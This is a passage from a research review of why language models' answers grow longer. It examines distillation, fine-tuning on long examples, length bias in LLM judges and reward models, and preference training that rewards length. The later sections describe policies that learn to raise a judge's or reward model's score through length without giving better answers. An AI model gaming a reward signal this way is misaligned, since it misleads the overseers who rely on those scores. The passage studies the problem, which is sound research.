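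For comparison, Zhao, Chen and colleagues also tested other researchers' methods, including two that train on fixed sets of shortened reasoning. The first, which uses complete, concise solutions, shortened the smaller model's output by 23% and the larger model's by only 1%. The second, TokenSkip, deletes less important tokens from reasoning traces and trains on what remains. It made outputs longer, increasing the smaller model's average from 10,178 to 19,378 tokens and halving its accuracy.

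One explanation is that clipped, ungrammatical reasoning left the model unable to finish a problem. Another is that the model generated text without randomness, which often makes small reasoning models repeat themselves. TokenSkip's accuracy on a single attempt equalled its accuracy over many attempts on every benchmark, which suggests that it produced the same output each time. The shortened examples may therefore not be the only cause.

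The results also depended on the loss function. When the researchers divided each solution's loss by its own length, output length and accuracy both fell to nearly zero after about 250 steps. Training stayed stable when they instead divided by the length of the longest response in the batch. The earlier analysis of reinforcement learning showed that dividing by length favours shorter responses among correct answers. The collapse fits that analysis because this method trains only on correct answers.

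### Habits that carry over between prompts

For judge training to lengthen ordinary answers, a habit learned under one kind of prompt has to appear under another. Yang and colleagues found a small-scale example of this in their work on on-policy distillation. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off, so the results concern visible text. The researchers trained versions of the student on the same mathematics problems with three different prompts:

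- an instruction to solve the problem step by step and put the result on a last line after "Answer:"
- an instruction to reason step by step and put the result in a box
- the problem alone

They then tested every version with each of the first two prompts. The version trained with the "Answer:" prompt generally wrote shorter responses than the others under both prompts. With the boxed-answer prompt, it was about as accurate as the other versions, so much of the others' extra length was probably unnecessary. All the versions used the correction for mismatched end tokens, so that mismatch can't explain the difference in length.

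The training prompt therefore had a lasting effect on length. But the instruction to reason step by step can't explain the pattern, because the version that wrote less had received it and one of the two that wrote more had not. Both test prompts also call for a worked solution to a mathematics problem, so they are much more alike than a judging prompt and an ordinary question.

In the runs without the end-token correction, one response solved a problem about two cyclists in 462 tokens, then continued for another 7,730 until it hit the token limit. Another repeated its final-answer block 704 times.

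The starting model made a large difference to these failures. Yang and colleagues also used copies of K2-Horizon-7B from several stages of its training, with the final copy as the teacher and earlier ones as students. Students that had already been through mid-training or SFT kept a stable output length. The student taken straight from pretraining eventually wrote almost every response up to the limit, even with the correction. Its run was twice as long as the others, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the result is another reason to compare judge models only with models that had the same starting point.

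Some length growth in on-policy distillation may come from the objective. The method scores each token by comparing the probabilities that the teacher and the student give it, and ignores what comes next. Continuing a response usually leads to more text on which the two models disagree, while stopping does not. If training counted those later disagreements, it would add a further push toward stopping:

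Missing push toward stopping = p · C

Here p is the student's current probability of stopping and C is its expected disagreement with the teacher in later text. Neither can be negative, so the usual method never pushes harder toward stopping than the fuller one would. As the student becomes more like the teacher, C shrinks, and so does the difference between the two methods. This fits the temporary growth that Yang and colleagues saw early in training even after they corrected the end tokens, although they call this effect only a plausible contributor.

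### Long examples without a reasoning trace

Models' outputs can get longer without training on reasoning traces. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on the 1,000 longest responses in Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with machine-written answers. They compared these models with models trained on all of Alpaca, on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that GPT-3.5 rated highest, and on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that other researchers had selected or written by hand. The table gives the average length, in characters, of each model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0.

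| Training examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 586 | 556 | 450 |
| 1,000 highest-rated | 745 | 540 | 502 |
| 1,000 longest | 1,810 | 1,104 | 937 |
| LIMA | 1,360 | 1,097 | 1,197 |

The highest-rated examples are the best control because they come from the same source and there are the same number of them. Choosing the longest examples instead roughly doubled answer length, or a little more. The researchers selected only for length, though some long answers no doubt contain explanations.

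Llama-2-7B's answers grew partly because the model sometimes failed to stop. When the researchers raised the answer limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the average length rose from 1,810 to 2,290 characters. At about four characters per token, an answer that ran on to the new limit would gain roughly 8,200 characters, so 6% of answers could account for the whole increase. Without those answers, the average under the original limit would be about 1,400 characters, still more than twice the average after training on all of Alpaca.

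However, output length didn't rise in proportion to the length of the SFT examples. LIMA's examples are more than twice as long as the longest 1,000 in Alpaca, but the Llama models trained on LIMA didn't write longer answers than those trained on the long Alpaca examples. LIMA's requests came mostly from online forums, and models may have learned to answer only requests of that kind at great length. When a model was trained on a rewritten version of the long Alpaca examples, its answers gradually became shorter after the early stage of training, while its win rate kept improving. Ren and colleagues saw a similar surge and decline in length with reasoning traces, so this pattern isn't specific to such traces either.

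Training on the longest examples did more than make the models' answers longer. In 425 comparisons, human evaluators told to ignore length preferred the model trained on these examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time. Two LLM judges still preferred that model when the researchers made the answers about equally long by preventing the other model from ending an answer before 150 tokens.

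A much smaller change to the data produced a similar increase in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to make a model answer moral and religious questions in line with Islamic scholarly traditions. The researchers added about 2,800 expert-curated answers to an SFT set of roughly 2.9 million examples, or about one in a thousand. The control was the same version of Gemma 3-4B, trained the same way but without those answers. On 150 new questions, the average answer grew from 152 words in the control to 340 in the model trained with them. Sencar and colleagues report an increase of about 2.7 times, but their averages give a ratio of 2.2, and their medians, 151 and 260 words, give 1.7.

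The researchers excluded samples with extended reasoning traces from the training examples, so the model didn't learn length from long hidden reasoning. But the experts' answers were supposed to explain their conclusions, distinguish between scholarly positions and supply context. That is also reasoning, though it appears in the visible text and, unlike a chain of thought, may come after the conclusion. The experiment can't separate the effect of this visible reasoning from the effect of the examples' length.

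The trained model's answers grew unevenly in length. The upper quartile rose from 199 to 490 words, while the lower quartile rose only from 98 to 145. The experts had meant simple questions to get short answers and contested ones to get fuller treatment, and this spread roughly fits the model having learned that distinction. The experts preferred the trained model's answer in 51.3% of judgments and the control's in 14.4%, although they often disagreed about individual questions. Longer answers were more likely to win, but the difference in length explained only about 13% of the variation in which answer won (r = 0.355).

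This study supports one step in the argument about judge models, that a length habit from SFT can survive later training, because the trained model and the control both went through the same DPO stage after SFT. Adding preference pairs from the same experts to the DPO stage hardly changed the average response length, which was 335 words. The study leaves open whether the habit carries over to other topics, since the test questions covered the same topics as the curated examples. A model can learn to discuss religious law at length and still answer unrelated questions briefly.

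### No test isolates judge training

The nearest comparison for judges is in *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), which studies models that rate texts such as short stories, news summaries and chatbot responses. To separate the effect of reasoning from the general benefit of SFT, the researchers trained the same base model on the final ratings alone. This is the right change to the data, but they measured the quality of the ratings, so the result doesn't show whether training on reasoning makes an assistant wordier. The Think-J experiments that removed or shortened the explanations in judgments have the same limitation, because Huang and colleagues scored the resulting models on judging benchmarks.

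No published experiment appears to train a judge with and without written reasoning and then measure its replies to ordinary requests. Hermes 4 would be a convenient model for such an experiment. Its developers trained it on the finished examples from their data generator and on the intermediate steps used to make them, including another model's assessments of the answers. They describe the result as a substantial specialisation in judging. Someone with the data could repeat the training without those assessments, or with only their scores.

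Comparing full judgments with bare verdicts would still be hard to interpret, because removing the reasoning also removes most of the training text. In the earlier example of four 400-token judgments for every 150-token chat answer, chat supplies about 9% of the training tokens. Cutting each judgment to a five-token verdict raises that share to 88%. The verdict-only model might then write shorter replies because it learned more from the chat examples, regardless of how the reasoning affects length. Researchers could avoid this by weighting the loss so that chat counts equally in both versions, or by adding a third version whose verdicts come with 400 tokens of plain summary instead of reasoning.

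## Controlled tests of whether judges prefer longer answers

Under the judge-preference explanation, judges reward length itself, not just the useful content that often comes with it. Researchers test this by constructing or selecting pairs of answers in which the longer answer is no better than the shorter one.

Researchers had already described a preference for longer answers in LLM judges in 2023, and one group found it stronger in LLM judges than in people, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). Those judges are now several generations old, so the newer tests matter more.

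### Padding and truncation

In a padding test, the longer answer has more words but supposedly nothing of value to add. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used 50 questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, facts and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version averaging 178 words that was supposed to add detail but no new facts. The judge could choose either answer or call a tie, and a tie was the correct verdict. The score is

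Padding score = share of pairs where the judge chooses the longer answer − share where it chooses the shorter one

A judge that chooses the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 12 times, with 8 ties, scores 0.60 − 0.24 = +0.36.

This test isolates the effect of length only to the extent that the padding doesn't change an answer's quality. Soumik describes the additions as mostly filler, but some elaboration may well improve a 64-word answer to a coding question, and making a story three times as long changes its content. In a separate test, two people compared answers that differed only in formatting. Having people compare the padded pairs as well would show whether readers also prefer the longer versions.

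In the truncation test, unlike the padding test, the longer answer is the better one. Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of it. All five judges in the study chose the full answer in at least 88% of pairs. This doesn't rule out length bias, because a judge that only counted words would also pass. The test does show whether judges that appear neutral on padded pairs can recognise a more complete answer.

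Lukassen and colleagues use 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reach the right result, one less clear than the other. They pad the less clear answer in one test and the clearer answer in another, so a judge that always picks the shorter answer can't pass both. The prompt also tells the judge to ignore length, so any bias they find is present despite that instruction.

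They also allow for judges that change their minds at random. Each judge sees the original pair twice, and the measure of bias is

Excess = share of verdicts that stay the same on a repeat − share that stay the same after padding

If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts but keeps only 90% of them after padding, the excess is 7 percentage points. Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess is above 5 points.

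### The accuracy gap

Instead of writing new answers, researchers can take existing pairs with a known better answer and sort them by length. The measure from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, mentioned earlier, does this:

Length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

Suppose a test has 100 pairs, and the better answer is longer in 70 of them. The judge gets 63 of those right, or 90%, but only 15 of the other 30, or 50%. Its length bias is the difference, 40 points. Its overall accuracy is still 78%, because the better answer is longer in most of the pairs. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds, the same judge would score 70%.

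For GPT-4o judging answers to questions about images, the gap was 32.9 points. This is a large effect, but length may not explain all of it, because the two groups of pairs can also differ in difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, the better answer doesn't name a park because the name isn't visible in the image, while the worse answer confidently supplies one. A judge could get such a pair wrong for reasons unrelated to length.

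The formula also uses human labels as the ground truth, so it measures only how much a judge's preference for length differs from the human raters' own.

### Length as a sign of information

Hu and colleagues offer a reason for judges' preference. They split the quality that a judge perceives in an answer, which determines its win rate, into two parts:

Quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as its conditional entropy given the instruction, which is roughly how much of the answer couldn't be predicted from the instruction alone. Information mass rises with word count in the data. On this account, judges reward information, and length appears to matter because longer answers usually contain more of it.

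To test the first part, they changed desirability while keeping information mass roughly constant. When the prompt asked GPT-4 for bias, contradictions, faulty logic, offensive language or broad, unrelated detail, its answers won less than half the time against its ordinary answers. They won more than half the time when the prompt asked for relevance or sound reasoning. The earlier results for concise, detailed and tripled answers also fit this explanation, because pasting in two more copies of an answer adds words but no information.

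The split is more useful as an explanation than as a formula, because the two quantities have no common unit and Hu and colleagues don't estimate how much each contributes. Three copies of an answer are also an unusually obvious kind of padding. Needless background is harder to dismiss because it is new information in the statistical sense, even if no reader wants it. In one example from Hu and colleagues, where the task was only to decide whether a tweet is offensive, the GPT-4 judge preferred a redundant answer hundreds of words long, while people preferred the shorter reference. A preference for information can therefore still be a length bias.

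Hu and colleagues found the same preference in ten reward models, which give scores instead of written verdicts. When scoring the concise, ordinary and detailed answers, all ten ranked detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. The average scores were 4.09 for detailed answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 1.16 for concise ones.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* comes closer to separating information from length. GPT-4o first picked the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. When it then judged the pairs, it chose the better answer in 85.3% of those where that answer was also the more informative one, but in only 26.3% of the others, a gap of 59.0 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o and between 34 and 40 points for three other judges, so length does not explain most of the preference for informative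 answers.

Removing the image strengthened the judges' preference for informative answers by up to 18.6 points. This is consistent with judges relying on how thorough an answer seems when they can't check the facts. Even if the information-mass account is right, the information judges reward may be false.

### Two audits that disagree

Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions about current judges. Soumik found that some of them strongly prefer padded answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, audited 21 judges from nine providers and found almost no preference for longer answers. On 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, they measured the correlation between each judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. Every correlation was below 0.011, and they concluded that sensitivity to length had fallen substantially over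 two generations of models.

The age of the judges can't explain the disagreement, because all five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21.

| Judge | Padding score (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

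The providers may have updated some of these models between the two studies, but that probably doesn't explain the difference for Llama, which is the largest, because Llama's weights are public.

With 50 pairs and no ties, a padding score has a margin of error of about ±0.27. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly above zero, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers is a net six pairs out of 50 and could easily be chance. *Judging the Judges* also states at one point that all the judges had negative scores on padded pairs, which its own results contradict. The statement is apparently left over from an earlier analysis that used an answer's position instead of its length. The correlations are too small to rank the judges, since chance alone would typically produce values of around 0.02 with the number of pairs used to calculate them.

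The padding score and the correlation can be compared because they would be equal if the answers in every pair differed in length by the same amount, the longer one came first half the time, and the judge never called a tie. The large gap between a score of 0.44 and a correlation of 0.001 therefore needs explaining.

The task probably explains some of the difference. The answers in a padded pair are supposed to be equally good, so length is one of the few things that can decide the verdict. MT-Bench pairs contain ordinary answers from different models, and often one is plainly better. A judge whose verdicts depend on length only in close cases would have a lower correlation on MT-Bench.

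But this can't easily explain a correlation as low as 0.001. In the 400 MT-Bench pairs that Soumik sampled, 24% of the human verdicts were ties. If Llama treated the same share of pairs as it treated the padded ones, and its other verdicts were unrelated to length, the correlation would be about 0.24 × 0.44 = 0.11, a hundred times the measured value. Differences in length vary in practice, which would lower this figure somewhat, but not nearly to 0.001.

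Three other explanations are possible. The expanded answers in the padding test may have been better, in which case much of Llama's 0.44 isn't bias. Longer answers in MT-Bench may have been slightly worse on average, which would offset a preference for length. The calculation could also be responsible. Norman and colleagues showed the judge each pair in both orders. If the analysis doesn't reverse the sign of the length difference when the answers swap places, the two halves cancel out for any consistent judge. This last explanation is speculative, but they plan to release the individual verdicts, so anyone will be able to check it. Calculating the same correlation for the human votes would also help.

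Norman and colleagues warn against concluding that length bias is solved. They used a single judging prompt and turned off or limited reasoning in most models that have a reasoning mode. Their comparison with earlier judges is also rough, because the 2023 studies they cite used different methods.

GPT-4o's length bias varies with the task. It was close to neutral in both audits but had the 32.9-point gap on questions about images. A judge may be unaffected by padding in short text answers but still favour long answers when it has trouble checking them.

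Soumik also gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five had a stronger preference for the formatted version than they had for or against padding. Ordinary long answers often have more formatting than short ones, so a preference for formatting can appear to be a preference for length in an audit that measures only length.

### Judges compared with people

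People often prefer longer answers too, so some researchers compare judges with human raters rather than with a perfectly neutral standard. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) did this for spoken conversations. It had human raters and three models compare pairs of responses, and measured length bias as the share of comparisons won by the longer recording minus the share won by the shorter one.

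| Rater | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17.3 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 42.9% | 14.2 |
| Human raters | 56.5% | 43.5% | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 48.0% | 4.1 |

Du and colleagues conclude that LLM judges overvalue length more than people do, emphasising the comparison between 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and 12.9 for the human raters. The evidence for this is weak. Qwen-Omni-Turbo was the most biased of the three models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred length much less than the human raters did. Even Qwen-Omni-Turbo chose the longer response only about two percentage points more often than the humans did, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

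The responses also came from real systems of varying quality, so none of these figures isolates the effect of length. If the better systems spoke for longer, even a perfect judge would have a positive score. A recording's length in seconds also depends on how fast the system speaks.

Hu and colleagues collected human votes, and their GPT-4 judge chose both detailed and concise answers slightly more often than people did, so there is no simple difference here either. Some judges probably favour length more than people do, but this isn't true of judges in general.

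### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested whether reasoning before deciding helps a judge disregard extra words that add nothing. The judge was Qwen3-4B, a small open model whose reasoning trace users can switch on or off. They took questions with verifiable answers from RewardBench and had another model pad the worse answer. The judge's consistency, presumably the share of verdicts that the padding left unchanged, was 73.86% without the trace and 83.48% with it. Most of the improvement came on difficult chat questions, where consistency rose from 59.45% to 71.89%.

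Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. Its consistency when they were swapped rose from 83.36% to 91.27%. Reasoning reduced the number of changed verdicts by about 37% in the padding test and 48% in the order test. The same model also became more accurate on ordinary pairs, with its score on difficult chat questions rising from 60.1% to 78.8%, which may explain why it was harder to mislead in both tests.

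Some of the improvement may not involve bias. Both modes generate text with some randomness, so a few verdicts would change on a second attempt even without padding. Lukassen and colleagues' excess measure would subtract those changes, but a plain consistency score does not.

Soumik's results suggest the opposite. A prompt that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict moved GPT-4o's padding score from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from +0.24 to +0.32, Llama's hardly changed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at +0.40. None of the five models showed a weaker preference for the longer answer. The baseline prompt also asked for some reasoning along with the verdict, so the test compared more reasoning with less, rather than with none.

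With only 50 pairs, these changes depend on a few verdicts. GPT-4o's shift is equivalent to seven or eight verdicts switching from the shorter answer to the longer one. Claude's shift may partly come from calling fewer ties, because its tie rate on MT-Bench fell from 24% to 4% under the same prompt. That explanation is less plausible for GPT-4o, whose ties became more common on MT-Bench.

More reasoning made Claude more favourable to padding but also more accurate overall as a judge. Its agreement with human verdicts rose from 58.0% to 65.2% on MT-Bench and from 74.0% to 87.0% on LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficially attractive features.

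The two studies are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when there is an error to find. Jayarao and colleagues padded the worse answers to questions with checkable results, so a judge that worked through the problem could find the error. In Soumik's pairs, neither answer was supposed to be better, so careful analysis finds no fault in the longer one but may find extra details that look like merits. Soumik similarly suggests that a more elaborate prompt may lead the judge to see the longer answer as more thorough. One could test this explanation by running the same judge, with and without a reasoning trace, on padded wrong answers and padded correct ones.

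Directing the judge's reasoning toward errors seems to help. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions into a reference, and compares the originals with it. This reduced GPT-4o's length gap from 32.9 to 20.3 points and raised its accuracy from 66.5% to 75.8%. A simpler procedure, using the judge's own answer as the reference, reduced the gap further, to 16.9 points, but accuracy fell to 65.1% because the judge began to reject correct details that its own answer had left out.

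Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. They found these models more biased than LLM judges from 2026, which gave a short explanation before their verdicts. However, this result covers many kinds of bias, and the two groups differ in training as well as in whether they write an explanation.

### Post-training and small judges

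A judge's preference for length may come from its own training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) studied this by following two families of open 7B models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through SFT and DPO.

At each stage, the model judged 200 pairs of very short stories written by the other family. The researchers measured the probability that its next token would be A or B, averaged over both orders of the stories, rather than asking for a written verdict, because base models are poor at following instructions. They estimated how this probability depended on the stories' lengths and on how predictable their wording was.

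Training made the judges more sensitive to story length and to the order of the stories, but hardly changed their preference for predictable writing. The judges wrote no reasoning, so the length of their own analysis can't have caused these changes. They received ordinary assistant training, not training on judgments. A small judge can therefore become more sensitive to length without learning to write step-by-step verdicts.

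The added sensitivity to length may not be a fault. The stories were limited to 220 tokens, and some were barely stories, including one OLMo-2 completion that was the single word "Silence". A judge that learned to reject such fragments would appear more sensitive to length, and its choices would often be right. Training can also make a model more decisive, which would increase the measured effect of any feature that already influenced its choices. Greater decisiveness can't be the whole explanation, though, because the effect of predictability should then have grown too.

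## Output length of models trained on judges' preferences

Even a judge with a weak preference for longer answers can make a policy noticeably wordier, because training picks the answers with the most extreme scores from many candidates, then repeats this with the new model's answers.

### From the judge's choice to a longer answer

Many developers train a policy in rounds, each with four steps:

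1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A judge or reward model scores the answers.
3. The developers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and train the policy on the pairs with DPO.
4. The updated policy writes the answers for the next round.

Training on a judge's preferences can lengthen a model's answers even if the judge's scores correlate only weakly with length. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each prompt, with an average of 200 words and a standard deviation of 40, and the correlation between score and length is 0.2, so that length explains 4% of the variation in scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the eight is on average about 1.42 standard deviations above the mean score. Its expected length is therefore 0.2 × 1.42 × 40 ≈ 11.4 words above average. The worst answer's is the same amount below, so the chosen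 and rejected answers in the training pairs differ by about 23 words on average. If each round of training only raised the average to the length of the chosen answers, and the spread grew in proportion, answers would be about 25% longer after four rounds. DPO can lengthen answers by more than this because it has no target length.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows a similar overshoot in the number of bold section headings, rather than words. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 sections per answer before training. DPO on pairs in which a three-section answer beat a two-section one raised this to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left it nearly unchanged at 6.1. SFT on the three-section answers alone lowered it to 4.4. DPO therefore moved the model in the direction of the difference between the paired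 answers, even though both had fewer sections than it already wrote. SFT can overshoot too, as training on nine-section answers produced 24.6 sections. The length gap in real preference data is also much noisier than the section gap in these artificial pairs.

### Rewards that mostly track length

This kind of length growth predates the widespread use of LLM judges. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied reward models trained on three sets of preferences: WebGPT (human ratings of long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They used each reward model to train a Llama-7B policy with PPO, the older RL method, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. They did not train the policy on any new example answers during PPO, with or without reasoning.

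They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

Length-only reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |

The reward is highest when an answer has the target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate against the SFT model, as judged by a panel of LLM-based raters.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
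|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| PPO with the reward model | 230 (58%) | 257 (58%) | 94 (63%) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 118 (56%) | 252 (59%) | 98 (64%) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 141 (48%) | 249 (57%) | 117 (52%) |

Training on the length-only reward matched training on the reward model almost exactly. This reflects poorly on the reward models, but it doesn't show that the raters judged answers by length alone. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight SFT answers was longer than the answers from length-only PPO but won far less often, so length-only training must have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for diverging from the SFT model kept the policy from repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, answers on those two tasks grew to more than 160 tokens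 and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons. So some of the value of the extra length probably came from useful content.

To see how much of PPO's gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared SFT and PPO answers whose lengths fell in the same 20-token band. Improvement within the bands made up 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few SFT and PPO answers had similar lengths. A run with a stronger penalty kept the lengths closer and gave 15%, which is still low.

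Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Balancing the WebGPT pairs by length removed the correlation but cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so the original model had evidently learned little apart from length. Data augmentation worked better, halving the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

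They also changed PPO without changing the reward models. Rescaling the rewards reduced the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the model still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Most of the increase in length on that task was therefore unnecessary for winning. On the other two tasks, the same change lowered the win rate to 46% and 41%. Answers remained longer than the SFT model's in every run that trained successfully. The PPO objective may have contributed, since some open-source PPO code divides by response length.

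### Models that judge their own answers

A policy can also act as its own judge. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 ordinary conversations and 1,630 judgments. Each judgment contained a written justification followed by a score out of five. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times, and the researchers trained it with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. They did this twice, with 3,964 pairs in the first round and 6,942 in the second.

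They compared their starting model, which was fine-tuned on conversations and chain-of-thought judgments, with the same base model fine-tuned on the conversations alone. No such comparison exists for RISE-Judge. GPT-4 judged the two models' answers to 256 ordinary prompts, and each model won about 31% of the comparisons, with the rest tied. Adding chain-of-thought judgments to SFT therefore had no visible effect on the quality of ordinary answers. A large increase in length would probably have changed the win rates, although they don't measure length directly. This was also a weaker test than RISE-Judge's training would be, because judgments made up a third of the examples instead of four-fifths and the prompt limited each justification to 100 words.

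The raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% after SFT to 15.4% after the first DPO round and 20.4% after the second. Yuan and colleagues noted that the answers also became longer, so the raw win rate overstates the improvement if the GPT-4 judge favoured length. The answers grew even though the scoring instructions reserved the fifth point for answers without extraneous information. The DPO pairs contained answers but no written judgments, so the model wasn't imitating step-by-step verdicts in these rounds.

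In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model judges both its answers and its own judgments, and training improves its answering and its judging. The method's length-control parameter strongly affected both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. Simply filtering long answers out of the training data lowered both rates. A balanced setting of the parameter worked better, presumably because many long answers were worth learning from.

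*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports results for a 7B model trained with three rounds of DPO on pairs ranked by an external reward model. Without a length penalty, the model's answers averaged about 5,600 characters by the third round, nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, and its length-controlled win rate was only 12%, far below its raw rate. With a length penalty in the DPO loss, answers did not grow significantly and both win rates reached about 50%. This shows that the model could improve without the extra length, but it doesn't identify what caused the growth.

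### What remains at equal length

A judge may still have good reasons to prefer the trained model. The table shows Hu and colleagues' full results for Tülu 2 before and after DPO. AdapAlpaca is the test that matches answer lengths.

| Model size | Words per answer | AlpacaEval win rate | AdapAlpaca win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
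| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

In percentage points, matching lengths removed about a third of the gain from DPO for the smallest model and a sixth for the largest. These fractions may understate the role of length, because the models had higher win rates on AdapAlpaca before DPO. DPO multiplied the 7B model's win rate by 2.3 on AlpacaEval but by only 1.5 on AdapAlpaca. For the 70B model, the figures were 2.1 and 1.6.

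All three models used the same preference labels and DPO objective, so comparing them can't show which of the two made the answers longer.

### Hidden thoughts and visible answers

Thought Preference Optimization helps test whether reasoning itself makes outputs longer, because the judge sees the model's answers but not its thoughts. In *Thinking LLMs* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote eight outputs for each prompt, each with a thought section followed by an answer. The researchers then ran DPO on the full outputs, thoughts included, whose answers the judge rated best and worst. They trained a baseline the same way but without thoughts.

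They found length control necessary for both models, especially with a judge that writes a chain of thought before its verdict. Without length control, the baseline's answers grew by about 15% in a single round. This baseline had no thought section and no new examples to imitate, so the growth didn't require reasoning before the answer.

Their correction adjusts the scores before choosing the pairs:

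Adjusted score = N(score) − ρ · N(length)

For each prompt, N subtracts the average over the eight outputs and divides by the standard deviation. In the earlier example, where scores and length had a correlation of 0.2, setting ρ to 0.2 would make the chosen and rejected answers equally long on average. The researchers used the smallest ρ at which the chosen answers were no longer than the rejected ones, usually between 0 and 0.5. The ρ needed for a judge is therefore a rough measure of how much its scores rise with length. It can't distinguish bias from quality, because scores would also rise with length if longer answers were better.

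The judge that wrote a chain of thought needed a larger length correction than ArmoRM, a reward model that only outputs a score. The two differ in much more than reasoning, but reasoning clearly didn't remove the judge's need for length control. Policies trained against judges that reason can still learn to get higher scores from the judge without giving better answers.

The table shows average lengths in characters before and after one round with the correction. One thought prompt did not specify the form of the thoughts, and the other required a draft answer and an evaluation of it.

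| Prompt | Thoughts | Visible answer |
|---|---|---|
| No thoughts | none | 2,878 → 2,787 |
| Open thoughts | 799 → 606 | 1,717 → 1,638 |
| Draft and evaluation | 2,193 → 1,613 | 1,300 → 1,431 |

With the correction, the baseline's answers became slightly shorter. The correction changed which answers the model learned to prefer but not the DPO loss, so this result supports the explanation that answers grow longer because of the judge's preferences, rather than because of a bias in the objective that is independent of the labels. DPO still amplifies any length gap in the labels.

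The lengths of thoughts and answers also changed independently. The prompt with the longest thoughts had the shortest answers, both before and after training. Over four rounds, the open thoughts shrank by 61% and the draft-and-evaluation thoughts by 30%, though the method didn't directly reward shorter thoughts. They shrank possibly because the researchers used outputs with formatting errors as rejected examples, and some long thoughts never reached an answer.

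A hidden thought can still lead to a longer answer. One trained model, asked which dog breed is smallest, drafted a 48-word reply naming the Chihuahua in its hidden thought, then considered adding "interesting facts or tidbits" to make it more engaging. The final answer had about 95 words and a heading. It added that exceptional specimens reach "a mere 10 inches", which is taller than the 6–9 inches it had just given as the average. The prompt had asked for a comprehensive and detailed answer, so the model may have been following instructions.

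These results are evidence against attributing all length growth to reasoning. They show that a judge's preferences can lengthen answers without chain-of-thought SFT, but they don't show whether such SFT can also lengthen them. The model began with a prompt that asked for thoughts and was never fine-tuned on long written analyses.

### Changing only the labels

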